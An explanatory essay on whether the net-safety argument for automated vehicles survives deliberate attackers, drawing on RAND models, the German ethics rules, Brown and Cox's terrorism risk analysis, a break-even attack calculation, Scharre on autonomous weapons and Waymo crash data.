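# Does "safer than humans on average" still hold when attackers can target an AI system?

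## The average-safety argument and what an attacker changes

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. Developers and some governments argue that these systems should be accepted because they cause less total harm than the human driving they replace. This is the net-safety argument, and the same reasoning appears in debates over medical software and general-purpose AI models. The argument relies on an average over the situations a system meets in ordinary use. An attacker selects or creates situations, so the average may be a poor guide to the harm an attack would do.

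Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its driverless cars have had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 270 million miles. In July 2025, however, fifty people disrupted its service without any hacking. They went to San Francisco's longest dead-end street at dusk and all ordered a Waymo at once. The organiser, software engineer Riley Walz, called it the first "WAYMO DDOS" (Bedigan, 2025), after the kind of cyberattack that floods a service with requests. The company disabled rides until the next morning, according to *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street* (Hong, 2026). A flaw in shared software that let one person stop every car in a fleet, or send the cars the wrong way, would be far more serious, and it would not affect the fleet's crash record until somebody used it.

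### The argument and its sources

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the net-safety argument for vehicles runs as follows:

1. Human drivers kill and injure a great many people.
2. An automated system driving the same miles would kill and injure fewer.
3. Each year of delay therefore costs lives that the system would have saved.
4. So regulators should allow the system once premise 2 holds, and should not wait for it to become nearly perfect.

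More than 39,000 Americans die in motor vehicle crashes in a year, a figure that a neurosurgeon cited in a *New York Times* article calling driverless cars a public health breakthrough. The surgeon compared them to a drug that works so well that doctors stop its trial early, because giving anyone a placebo would be unethical. In *AI vs. Human Drivers* (December 2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier set this argument beside an objection that also compares driverless cars to a drug. The objection is that regulators would halt a drug trial with as many deaths as the road trials have had, and a drug company could not defend itself by saying that some patients would have died of cancer anyway. Schneier found both arguments compelling, but both are about unintended crashes.

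The third premise draws mostly on work by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US policy research institute. They built a model that compares road deaths with and without automated cars, and ran it on 500 combinations of assumptions. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the runs. In one, cars only 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020. They improve with experience until they are about 90% safer in 2035, and they account for 80% of miles after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other run, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect, which takes until 2040. Buyers then adopt them faster, so the cars account for 80% of miles after 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in every scenario the two researchers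 tried.

The totals differ because the early cars have twenty more years on the road and because cars in wide use gather experience faster, so they improve sooner. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) takes as inputs the growth in miles travelled, changes in the safety of ordinary cars, the timing and extent of adoption, the effect on demand for travel, the safety of automated cars at first and over time, and how far owners can upgrade them. The inputs do not include deliberate attack. A user could lower the safety figure for some years to represent an attack, but nothing in the model would help in choosing the number. RAND lists cybersecurity, with liability and insurance, among the separate issues that will also affect when the cars reach the market.

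Despite these results, Kalra told RAND that the right moment for release "is probably somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a backlash after one crash could stall the whole industry. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, which develops automated vehicles, and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

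The other main source is Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which was appointed by the federal transport minister and chaired by a former constitutional judge. It wrote twenty rules. Rule 2 forbids licensing automated systems unless they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission called this condition a positive balance of risks, now usually positive risk balance in English, meaning that automated driving must cause less harm overall than human driving. Under rule 3, technically unavoidable residual risks do not rule out introducing a system if the balance is fundamentally positive. Under rule 6, introducing more highly automated systems "may be socially and ethically mandated" where they can limit damage that now occurs.

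Meeting rule 2 is necessary for a licence but does not guarantee one. iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, lost this distinction in its list of the report's key findings. The list calls automated driving an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers, which drops the "may" of rule 6 and turns a minimum requirement into a duty.

The commission also set conditions about attackers, which people who cite rule 2 seldom mention. Under rule 13, central control of all vehicles is ethically questionable if it cannot safely rule out manipulation of vehicle control. Rule 14 covers automated driving in general, which is justifiable only to the extent that conceivable attacks do not do enough harm to "lastingly shatter people's confidence in road transport". This test depends on public confidence and includes no comparison with human drivers, so a fleet could satisfy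 rule 2 on its crash record and fail rule 14 because of a single weakness. The commission did not explain how to measure such a loss of confidence before it happened.

### Hazards and threats

Engineers distinguish hazards from threats. A hazard is a source of accidental harm, such as a faulty software update or a power cut that turns off traffic lights. A threat is someone trying to cause harm, or to cause trouble that leads to harm. Safety engineering developed to deal with hazards, and security engineering to deal with threats.

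An accidental failure and an attack can look alike from the street. On March 31, 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the roads of Wuhan, and police blamed a system failure, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Gioino (2026) reported in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours, a few of them on overpasses and elevated roads. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo's local fleet of 800 to 1,000 cars blocked roads and got in the way of emergency vehicles. Neither event was reported as an attack, but the effect on passengers would have been much the same if someone had caused it on purpose.

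Past records are a better guide to future hazards than to future threats. Engineers can measure how often power cuts happen, and fixing one cause of failure removes that cause's share of the harm. The rate of attacks depends on what people decide to do, what they stand to gain and how hard the system is to break. Ten years without a successful attack may mean that the defences are good or that nobody has tried. When a company repairs one weakness, an attacker can look for another. The German commission recognised that dependence on digital systems brings both kinds of risk, from accidental failure to targeted hacking, and accepted them "as long as the risks are deemed to be low". A long record can support that judgement for hazards, but it is much less clear what could support it for threats.

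### What an attacker changes

An attacker changes which situations occur, how many copies of a system fail together, and who gets hurt. Each change weakens premise 2 in a different way.

A crash record reflects driving conditions roughly in proportion to how often they arise. Ordinary demand would almost never send fifty empty robotaxis to one dead-end street at dusk, but fifty people with phones arranged it in an evening. Someone who wants a situation to happen can make it certain, even if it is normally too rare to affect the average. The hardest case is an adaptive attacker, who studies a system and its defences and changes method until an attack works. The average mostly reflects the millions of situations the system handles well, while this attacker may need to find only one that it handles badly.

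The number of copies matters because human drivers mostly fail one at a time. Automated cars share software, maps, networks and remote staff, so one fault or attack can make many of them fail together, which is called common-cause failure. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that putting the same computer driver in every vehicle lets a whole fleet learn from each car's experience but also exposes the whole fleet to the same defect. The paper adds that an event affecting hundreds of cars at once could invalidate forecasts that assume random, independent failures. This matters for the RAND model because a large part of the benefit in that model comes from fast shared learning.

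Even in conventional cars, a weakness found in one vehicle can be shared by many. In 2015 two hackers took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a test driver was on a freeway, and Fiat Chrysler had to patch the software of about 1.4 million vehicles. Mary Cummings, then director of a robotics laboratory at Duke University, argued in a 2016 *San Francisco Chronicle* article, republished as Consumer Watchdog's *How Self-Driving Cars Could Become Weapons Of Terror*, that thousands of cars coordinating with their neighbours are a harder target than one central traffic system, which would be a single point of failure. The remote workers who help robotaxis out of difficult situations can also be a component that many cars share. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey opened an investigation into these workers in February 2026 and names national security among its concerns.

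Mean risk is expected harm, the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Tail risk is the risk of rare, very large losses, which a mean can hide. Suppose one system kills 100 people every year, and another kills nobody for 99 years and 10,000 people in the hundredth. Both average 100 deaths a year, but someone who watched the second system for a decade would very probably see no deaths. Insurers care about this distinction, and RAND's *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles* warns that some large-scale attacks on automated vehicles may not be insurable.

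The total number of deaths also doesn't show who the victims are. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They think the public might well reject it, and they treat positive risk balance as necessary but not sufficient. In accidents, a pattern like that would be an unlucky product of the design, but an attacker can create one deliberately by targeting a particular passenger, a neighbourhood or the route to a hospital. The people harmed need not be the ones who gained from safer travel.

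### Where the two sides disagree

Some of the strongest supporters of automated driving have considered attackers and still support it. In the same 2016 article, Kalra judged that the benefits "vastly outweigh the risks of people using them for nefarious purposes", though she also wanted security "baked into the vehicle and not pasted on as an afterthought". Her remark covers more than hacking, since the article also discusses a terrorist who loads a car with explosives and sends it to an address. Better protection against hacking would not help there, because the driving system would be working perfectly.

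Kara Kockelman, a transport engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, took a similar position ten years later, when robotaxis were carrying passengers in many US cities. She told Taiwan's Central News Agency that cybersecurity and hacking were the biggest risk (林, 2026, *無人計程車最大風險是駭客*, "The biggest risk of driverless taxis is hackers"). She still judged automated vehicles generally safer than human drivers, and thought that with enough support they could be five or even ten times as safe.

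Both halves of that view can be true. If automated cars did all US driving and were five times as safe as human drivers, they would prevent roughly 31,000 of the 39,000 yearly deaths. Attacks would have to kill about that many people every year, on average, to cancel the gain. The comparison therefore depends on how severe attacks can be. Kockelman described a mild harm, in which malicious software might force vehicles to stop until someone fixed the problem. Two people can accept the same crash statistics and reach opposite conclusions if one expects stalled cars and the other expects thousands of simultaneous crashes. Neither Kalra nor Kockelman estimated the worst case, so their statements about the balance are expert judgements, not measurements.

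Security specialists generally accept that automated vehicles have benefits. A post on the security-engineering blog Shostack + Friends grants that they could save many lives even if imperfect. *Future Environment Net Assessment Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), from the US Department of Homeland Security's Office of Cyber and Infrastructure Analysis, likewise expects many benefits alongside new cybersecurity risks. Security specialists object that an insecure system has not been shown to be safe, and safety engineers increasingly agree. Miles driven without a serious attack show only how safe the vehicles are when nobody attacks them, which is not enough to establish premise 2. Louay Abdelkader of QNX told Hong that safety and cybersecurity are "tied at the hip", though QNX sells software to carmakers and so has an interest in the answer.

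Manufacturers reply that they have blocked the dangerous attacks. Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, told US lawmakers that the controls for going, stopping and steering sit in a central layer that "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle", according to Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*. If that is right, it rules out the worst scenario, in which a stranger steers the car, but not others. The fifty people in San Francisco got the service switched off without touching the driving controls.

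### The evidence that bears on the dispute

Theory can show when a low mean is enough and when an attacker's freedom to choose makes it misleading. Crash statistics test premise 2 under the conditions that fleets have met so far. Attack experiments test whether systems with good average scores also hold up against an adaptive attacker. Real incidents and models of mass attack give some idea of how far one failure could spread. Surveys and established risk criteria show how much weight people and institutions give to tail risk when the mean is low.

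A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Security-informed safety is the practice of including threats from attackers in the safety case. Past data cannot give the probability of an attack that nobody has tried, so technical standards instead rate attack feasibility, meaning how hard the attack would be. Regulators often ask about unreasonable risk, the legal and engineering threshold above which a vehicle or feature counts as unsafe, whatever its average record. According to Koopman and Widen, the prevailing test in the United States and the European Union is the absence of unreasonable risk. The British test is whether risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Under either test, a regulator can order a manufacturer to repair a dangerous weakness in a car even if the car is safer on average than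 a human driver.

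## Theory: expected harm when someone is choosing the failure

### From a sum to a maximum

A crash rate is a weighted sum. Suppose a car can meet n kinds of situation. Kind i turns up on a share wᵢ of trips and then causes Lᵢ deaths on average. The expected harm per trip is:

H = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

Engineers can estimate the mean risk of ordinary use by driving a large fleet enough miles. A situation that kills four people but occurs on only one trip in a billion adds just four deaths per billion trips, so engineers could remove it without visibly changing the crash record.

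An attacker can ignore the weights. Let R be the set of situations that the attacker is able to bring about. If the attacker wants to kill as many people as possible, the harm per attacked trip is:

A = the largest Lᵢ among the situations in R

If the one-in-a-billion situation is the worst one in R, an attacked trip kills four people. Making that situation rarer in ordinary traffic lowers H but does not change A. R can also contain situations that add nothing to H because their weight is zero, such as a forged command that no car would ever receive in ordinary use.

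A low average loss, H, limits how often large losses can occur. By Markov's inequality, the chance of a loss of at least x is no more than H/x. If the average is one death per million trips, at most one trip in ten million can kill ten or more people. But this limit holds only for the mix of situations over which H is averaged, and an attacker replaces that mix.

The average can still be a good guide if every Lᵢ is small, as with a delivery robot too light and slow to kill anyone, or if attackers cannot reach the bad situations. The first condition concerns L and the second concerns R, and each needs separate evidence because a crash record contains little information about either. Attackers also have costs, may fail, and may want a ransom instead of deaths, so A is the most harm that an attack on one trip could do, and many attacks would do less.

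### Defending against chance and against choice

The change from a sum to a maximum also affects how a defender should spend a limited budget. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) shows this for a model in which damage at each site falls linearly as spending rises. The best policy against chance concentrates resources on the sites where they have the highest impact, while the best policy against an adversary spreads them to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing a budget in proportion.

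In an example with invented numbers, a fleet has two weaknesses. Weakness X would kill 100 people if triggered and has a 1% chance of causing an accident in a given year. Weakness Y would kill 60 and has a 5% chance. The developer can do eight units of engineering work, and each unit applied to a weakness cuts the deaths it would cause by ten.

| Plan | Deaths if X happens | Deaths if Y happens | Expected deaths a year by chance | Deaths if an attacker chooses |
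|---|---|---|---|---|
| No work | 100 | 60 | 4.0 | 100 |
| Two units on X, six on Y | 80 | 0 | 0.8 | 80 |
| Six units on X, two on Y | 40 | 40 | 2.4 | 40 |

The plan with the best average causes a third as many accidental deaths as the plan below it, but an attack would kill twice as many people. If regulators judge the developer only on its crash record, the developer has good reason to choose that plan even though it is worse against attackers. No plan in the example has both the fewest accidental deaths and the fewest deaths from an attack, so somebody has to decide how much average safety to give up for better protection against attackers.

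### Threat × vulnerability × consequence

A common way to include attacks in an average is to multiply three numbers: the probability of an attack (threat), the probability that it succeeds (vulnerability), and the loss if it does (consequence). The US Department of Homeland Security used methods based on this formula to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula ignores correlations between the three numbers, that the resulting risks cannot simply be added together, that the scores cannot be used to find the best way to divide a budget, and that the numbers are subjective and ambiguous.

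Multiplying the average chance of an attack by the average vulnerability understates the risk when attacks are correlated with vulnerability. Suppose an attack would succeed with 90% probability on half of all days and 10% on the other half, for an average of 50%, and that attackers strike on one day in ten. Multiplying the averages gives a 5% chance of a successful attack on any given day. If the attackers strike only on the more vulnerable days, the chance is 9%.

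The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) defended the formula, calling risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence a "philosophically suitable framework". This conflicts with Cox's position less than it seems to, because a function of three quantities can allow for an attacker who responds to vulnerability, while a product of three separate estimates cannot.

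Cox developed the criticism with Gerald Brown of the Naval Postgraduate School. They objected to analysing terrorism with probabilistic risk assessment, a method engineers first used for nuclear reactor accidents. Supporters of this use had claimed that estimating the probability of an attack is not fundamentally different from estimating that of an engineering failure. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that an attack probability depends on what the attacker knows, which can include the defender's own estimate. If experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, an attacker who reads the ranking might avoid the top two, expecting strong defences there, avoid the bottom two as too likely to fail, and carry out the third. The ranking would then be wrong because the attacker had used it to choose. Another attacker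 might choose whatever the experts rank as most likely to succeed, in which case a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem. In the paper's main example, an attacker must choose between plan A, which both sides think has a 30% chance of success, and plan B, which both think has a 60% chance. With no defence, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can spend the whole budget on one plan, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or split the budget, cutting the toll of either plan to 200,000. A conventional analysis recommends spending it all on B, because the attacker seems better off choosing B.

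Suppose the attacker can test B first and learn for certain whether it will work. The test has a 40% chance of showing that B will fail, in which case the attacker switches to A. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 576,000. The defender's estimates of success were correct in both cases, but the conventional analysis went wrong because it left out what the attacker would learn before acting.

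Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can test both plans, and one who cannot learn much about either. If both plans would work, the attacker in this example picks A. Their figures imply the following expected deaths:

| Defence | Attacker can test neither | Attacker can test B | Attacker can test both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 | 612,000 |
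| All on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 | 342,000 |
| Split | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know which column applies can choose the row with the smallest worst case, which here means splitting the budget. This is robust optimisation, and the paper recommends it when the defender can narrow the attack probabilities to a set but not to a single value. The method uses both the sum and the maximum, since the defender calculates an ordinary average for each column and then finds the worst column. If there is only one column, it gives the same answer as ordinary expected value.

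If the attacker turns out to know nothing new, splitting the budget loses 60,000 more lives than defending B. The method's result also depends on which attacks the defender includes as columns. Adding every imaginable attack may lead the defender to spend money on unrealistic ones, but if the real attack is left out, the defender can't count on the plan being robust to it.

### Modelling the attacker's decision

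In 2008 Cox recommended two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence. These models need to know what the attacker wants. Adversarial risk analysis relaxes that requirement by treating the attacker's goals and beliefs as uncertain. Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components*, applied it to a company that rents out automated cars. Their method has four steps:

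1. Set out the defender's problem: which protections to buy, and what losses could follow.
2. Set out each attacker's problem, with probability distributions for what the attacker values and how likely the attacker thinks each attack is to succeed.
3. Draw values from those distributions many times, find the attacker's best option each time, and count how often each attack comes out on top. The shares are the attack probabilities.
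4. Put those probabilities back into the defender's problem and find the best set of protections.

An attacker in this model targets a company only if doing so has a higher expected value than attacking a competitor or doing nothing. The probability of an attack is therefore an output of the model that changes when the company changes its defences or becomes a more attractive target.

The case simplifies a real one. A terrorist group and a criminal gang can attack the machine learning that interprets the car's surroundings, and the terrorists can also jam its wireless signals. Two competitors offer similar services. The model also includes untargeted threats, such as malicious software updates. With only the legally required insurance, the company had a 5% chance of losing more than €1.32 million in a year. The best affordable package cost €2,300 and added a defence for the machine learning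 and tools for patching and detecting intrusions. With it, the company had a 5% chance of losing more than €59,520 in a year. The average loss in the worst 5% of years fell from about €1.5 million to about €73,000.

These results depend on the distributions the analysts chose for the attackers' goals and beliefs. Camacho and colleagues varied the company's attitude to risk over a wide range and the best package stayed the same, but this does not test whether they described the attackers correctly. The case also counts only financial losses, damaged equipment and downtime, although the wider framework can include deaths and injuries. An attack on a competitor counts as no loss, which makes sense for the company, but a regulator would gain nothing from a defence that only sends the attacker to another fleet.

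### A break-even calculation

How likely would an attack have to be to cancel the benefit of safer driving? A simple formula gives the answer for any set of assumptions. The numbers below are illustrative, and none of them is a forecast. Let:

- h be deaths per mile with human drivers
- a be deaths per mile with the automated system, leaving out attacks
- m be the miles each vehicle drives in a year
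- f be the share of the fleet that an attack compromises
- k be the deaths per compromised vehicle

A fleet of N vehicles prevents N × m × (h − a) deaths a year. One attack kills N × f × k people. If the probability of an attack in any year is p, attacks kill p × N × f × k people a year on average. The two are equal when p has this value:

p* = m(h − a) / (fk)

If h is one death per 74 million miles and the system prevents 85% of those deaths, then a = 0.15h. We also assume that each vehicle drives 12,000 miles a year and that an attack kills one person for every ten vehicles it compromises, so k = 0.1. If an attack compromises 1% of the fleet, p* is about 14%, or one attack every seven years. If it compromises 10%, p* is about 1.4%, or one every 73 years.

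With a million vehicles, the system would save about 138 lives a year. An attack that reached 1% of the vehicles, or 10,000, would kill 1,000 people, and one that reached 10% would kill 10,000 people.

The assumed human death rate is higher than the current one. The US road safety regulator's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (NHTSA, 2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, or about one per 91 million, which lowers p* to about 11% and 1.1%. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which lowers p* to about 10% and 1%. As human driving becomes safer, automated driving prevents fewer deaths, so less frequent attacks are enough to cancel the benefit.

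The result is much more sensitive to f and k than to how well the system drives. If the system never caused a death in ordinary use, p* at f = 1% would rise only from 14% to 16%. Halving the share of the fleet that an attack can reach would double p* from 14% to 28%. The table shows p* for other values, using the original human death rate. Values above 100% represent the number of attacks a year that would cancel the benefit.

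| Share of fleet compromised | One death per 1,000 compromised vehicles | One per 100 | One per 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 attacks a year | 1.4 attacks a year | 14% |
| 10% | 1.4 attacks a year | 14% | 1.4% |
| 100% | 14% | 1.4% | 0.14% |

An attack that only stalls cars has a very small k, so it could hardly ever cancel the benefit. Mass crashes belong near the bottom right of the table. The formula counts 1,000 deaths in one attack the same as 1,000 separate deaths. Weighting large losses more heavily would lower p*.

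### Why fleet size cancels out, and when it doesn't

Doubling the fleet size N doubles both the lives saved each year and the deaths in an attack, so p* stays the same. This assumes that an attack reaches a fixed share of the fleet and that p does not depend on N.

The first assumption suits an attack on shared software, but not one in which the attacker has to handle each car or can only reach the cars in one depot. Attacks of the latter kind compromise a roughly fixed number of vehicles, so as the fleet grows, f shrinks and p* rises, which strengthens the net-safety argument.

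The second assumption fails if attackers want to do a lot of damage. The rental-fleet model has attackers compare targets by expected value, and a bigger fleet offers more to someone seeking mass casualties or a large ransom. Suppose that the yearly probability of an attack is one percentage point for every 1,000 deaths that an attack could cause, and keep f at 1% and k at 0.1:

| Vehicles | Deaths prevented a year | Deaths in one attack | Yearly attack probability | Expected attack deaths a year |
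|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 138 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| 10 million | 1,380 | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 20 million | 2,760 | 20,000 | 20% | 4,000 |

The benefit grows in proportion to fleet size, but expected attack deaths grow with the square of fleet size and overtake the benefit at about 14 million vehicles. The straight-line relationship is an assumption, and a larger company might be able to afford much better security. Still, the example shows how a small fleet could have a large net benefit that disappears as the same design spreads, even if each car drives just as well as before.

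### Adding attacks to the average

Supporters of the net-safety argument can reply that none of this refutes it. Analysts can add the expected number of deaths from attacks to the deaths from ordinary driving and compare the sum with the total for human drivers. This reasoning is correct, and the break-even formula uses it. The maximum still matters because it determines how many people die in an attack, but the calculation weights it by a probability.

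That probability is hard to estimate. The other two attack terms, f and k, depend partly on engineering. A developer can limit f by giving groups of vehicles separate keys or by sending updates to a few cars at a time, and can limit k by restricting what a remote command can do. With the original numbers and k = 0.1, p* reaches 100% when f is about 0.14%, or one vehicle in 725. If a developer could show that no attack would exceed that limit, automated driving would still be safer even with one attack every year, and nobody would need to estimate p. The argument would then hold, but the developer would have to prove the limit from the system's design, not its crash record.

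### Human-driven cars as weapons

Another reply is that human-driven cars can also be used in attacks. People can deliberately drive into crowds, and hackers can attack conventional cars, as the 2015 Jeep case showed. A fair comparison should therefore count only the attack deaths that automation adds.

This is right, and it can change the result a lot. Suppose a fleet of modern human-driven cars faces the same attacks as an automated fleet, but its drivers brake or steer in time to halve the deaths. Then only half of the attack deaths in the automated fleet are due to automation, and p* at f = 1% rises from 14% to 28%. If drivers could not prevent any of the deaths, attacks would kill the same number of people in both fleets and would not affect the comparison. The baseline must be a new human-driven car with an internet connection, since that is what many buyers would otherwise drive.

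Each ramming attack needs somebody willing to drive the vehicle, so the number of attackers limits the number of vehicles. An automated car that won't drive into people could prevent some of these attacks, so automation might even reduce the risk from single-vehicle attacks. A software attack doesn't need a driver in each car, so one person could in principle turn thousands of vehicles into weapons. Counting only the risk that automation adds therefore removes much of the concern about individual attacks but leaves most of the concern about fleet-wide ones.

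### Deterrence

Attackers may also hold back because they fear punishment or expect to fail. Fear of punishment works best on people who have something to lose and whom the authorities can identify. Keohane and Zeckhauser argued that threatened retaliation can no longer be the main way to contain enemies who are terrorists. Such threats may still restrain a criminal gang or a government. A government might also keep an attack ready for a war, in which case p depends on the chance of war and a decade without attacks provides little reassurance.

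A more promising approach is to persuade attackers that they will fail. Brown and Cox suggest that defenders could reveal credible information about their research and countermeasures, so that attackers no longer expect to find a weakness the defenders have missed. They note that deterrence has no role in risk assessment for accidents, since publishing a safety report does not make a component less likely to fail.

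However, they overstate their case in saying that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can test both plans. An attacker who can test both gives up whenever neither would work, which lowers the probability of an attack from 100% to 72%. But this removes only attacks that would have failed. Every remaining attack succeeds, so the probability of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% when the attacker has to guess.

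### Why past attacks are a poor guide to p

All of these replies depend on an estimate of p, or of how much p falls. Past attacks are weak evidence for either, even on the generous assumption that attacks arrive at random with a constant probability. If p were 14% a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no attack in 20 years. Ruling out a p of 1.4% with the same confidence would take about 216 years without an attack. More driving does not shorten the wait, because a year is roughly one observation for a fleet-wide attack, even if the fleet drives hundreds of millions of miles in that time. Each of those miles is new evidence only about ordinary crashes.

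Attackers also change, which makes old data less relevant. *Acts of Nature and Potential Acts of Terrorists*, a paper about water systems, calls terrorist acts "unique episodes" and contrasts them with ordinary water management, where planners can expect the future to resemble the past.

Even a long record of attacks can point in the wrong direction. Brown and Cox constructed an example with more than 2,000 past attacks of two types. Type A succeeded 46% of the time and type B only 11%, so a defender would naturally strengthen the defences against A. But the attackers know that some of them are experts and others are not:

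| | Type A attacks | Type B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 succeeded (91%) |
| Others | 5 of 100 succeeded (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeeded (10%) |
| Total | 505 of 1,100 succeeded (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeeded (11%) |

Type B is easier for both groups. It looked harder only because the experts had mostly chosen type A. If better defences against A lead attackers to switch to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. With cars, too, a type of attack might have a low success rate because only amateurs have tried it.

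Barry Ezell, whose work Brown and Cox had criticised, answered that intelligence analysts estimating attack probabilities do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have. They also quoted an evaluation of a US military system for forecasting political crises, which found that simple models came close to the system's accuracy targets by relying heavily on past events, but missed every new outbreak of conflict. Similarly, someone who predicts every year that nobody will attack a robotaxi fleet will be right until the first attack.

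p is still meaningful. Analysts can use adversarial risk analysis to estimate how p would change with a new defence under stated assumptions, and a range for p may be enough for a decision if the whole range lies well below p*. But such estimates rest on judgements about attackers, so they don't warrant the same confidence as a crash rate measured over millions of miles.

### Autonomous weapons and failing all together

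The military debate about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human approval, produced a similar argument. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, accepted that such a weapon might fail less often than one under human control. He argued that a fleet of them could still be more dangerous because of common-cause failure.

His argument depends on "damage potential", his term for the harm a system could do before a human can correct it. He compared weapons that use the same sensor and software to find enemy radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target that a person has chosen. The Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, but it can hit only one target. A hypothetical autonomous drone could keep hitting targets until it ran out of missiles. If the shared software began mistaking friendly radars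 for enemy ones, the same fault could cause far more damage in the drone than in the missile.

Commanders must then add up the damage potential of every system of that type in use. In the break-even formula, this corresponds to N × f × k, with f close to 100% if all the systems have the same flaw. Human soldiers make many mistakes, but Scharre thought it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make the same one in the same way. Soldiers can also reject an absurd instruction. If they hear a radio order to attack friendly forces, they may well recognise it as an enemy trick, while a machine may carry it out.

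Scharre's real-world example is the US Patriot air defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two of their 11 engagements (18%). Those two mistakes were a tiny fraction of the millions of times that a battery could have observed a friendly aircraft. The people supervising the system failed to prevent either mistake, but they were able to stop the batteries from firing again. Scharre argued that a fully autonomous version could have shot down many more. That claim is a counterfactual, and the Patriot losses were accidents, so the case supports his point about human intervention better than his point about attackers.

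He also considered cutting a weapon's communications to protect it from hackers. This would close one route into the system, but malicious software could still get in during maintenance, and commanders would then have no way to take back control. An attack would be less likely, but a successful one would do more harm. Designers of automated cars face a similar choice about remote access, which can help an operator stop a compromised fleet but can also help an attacker compromise it.

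By contrast, CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War*, a 2018 report from a US defence research organisation, concluded that the real risk of civilian casualties and friendly fire from the commonly discussed dangers of autonomy was low, partly because armed forces use weapons within a larger process that involves people. If someone in that process can halt a failing weapon in time, this answers much of Scharre's concern, but it is a weaker answer for systems that act faster than people can respond. Scharre used the phrase "merely the illusion of control" for the example of a passenger expected to grab the wheel of an automated car in dense highway traffic.

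## Crash statistics from deployed fleets

The break-even calculation depends partly on how safely a system drives when nobody attacks it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, explains in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that US companies must report their driverless cars' crashes to the federal government, but not the distance the cars travel. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so researchers can calculate a crash rate for Waymo but not for its competitors.

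### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's main peer-reviewed study, by Kusano and colleagues, appeared in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver ("rider-only" miles) up to January 2025. The cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo also reported 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 82% fewer involving cyclists, 82% fewer involving motorcyclists and 96% fewer at intersections.

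By the end of June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas, and Waymo had updated the comparison:

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
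| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from the published percentages and differences. Three serious crashes is a small number, so the true average could be as high as about nine, with only three occurring by chance. Even nine would be a reduction of roughly 85%.

The "expected" column comes from a human benchmark, which Waymo's researchers build in four steps:

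1. They take police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
2. They count crashed vehicles, not crashes. Two human drivers who hit each other make one crash but two crashed vehicles, and the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Comparing Waymo's crashed cars with the number of human crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as it is.
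3. They raise the human figure for injury crashes, because people fail to report an estimated 32% of them to the police. They make no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.
4. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since crash rates are generally higher in dense parts of a city.

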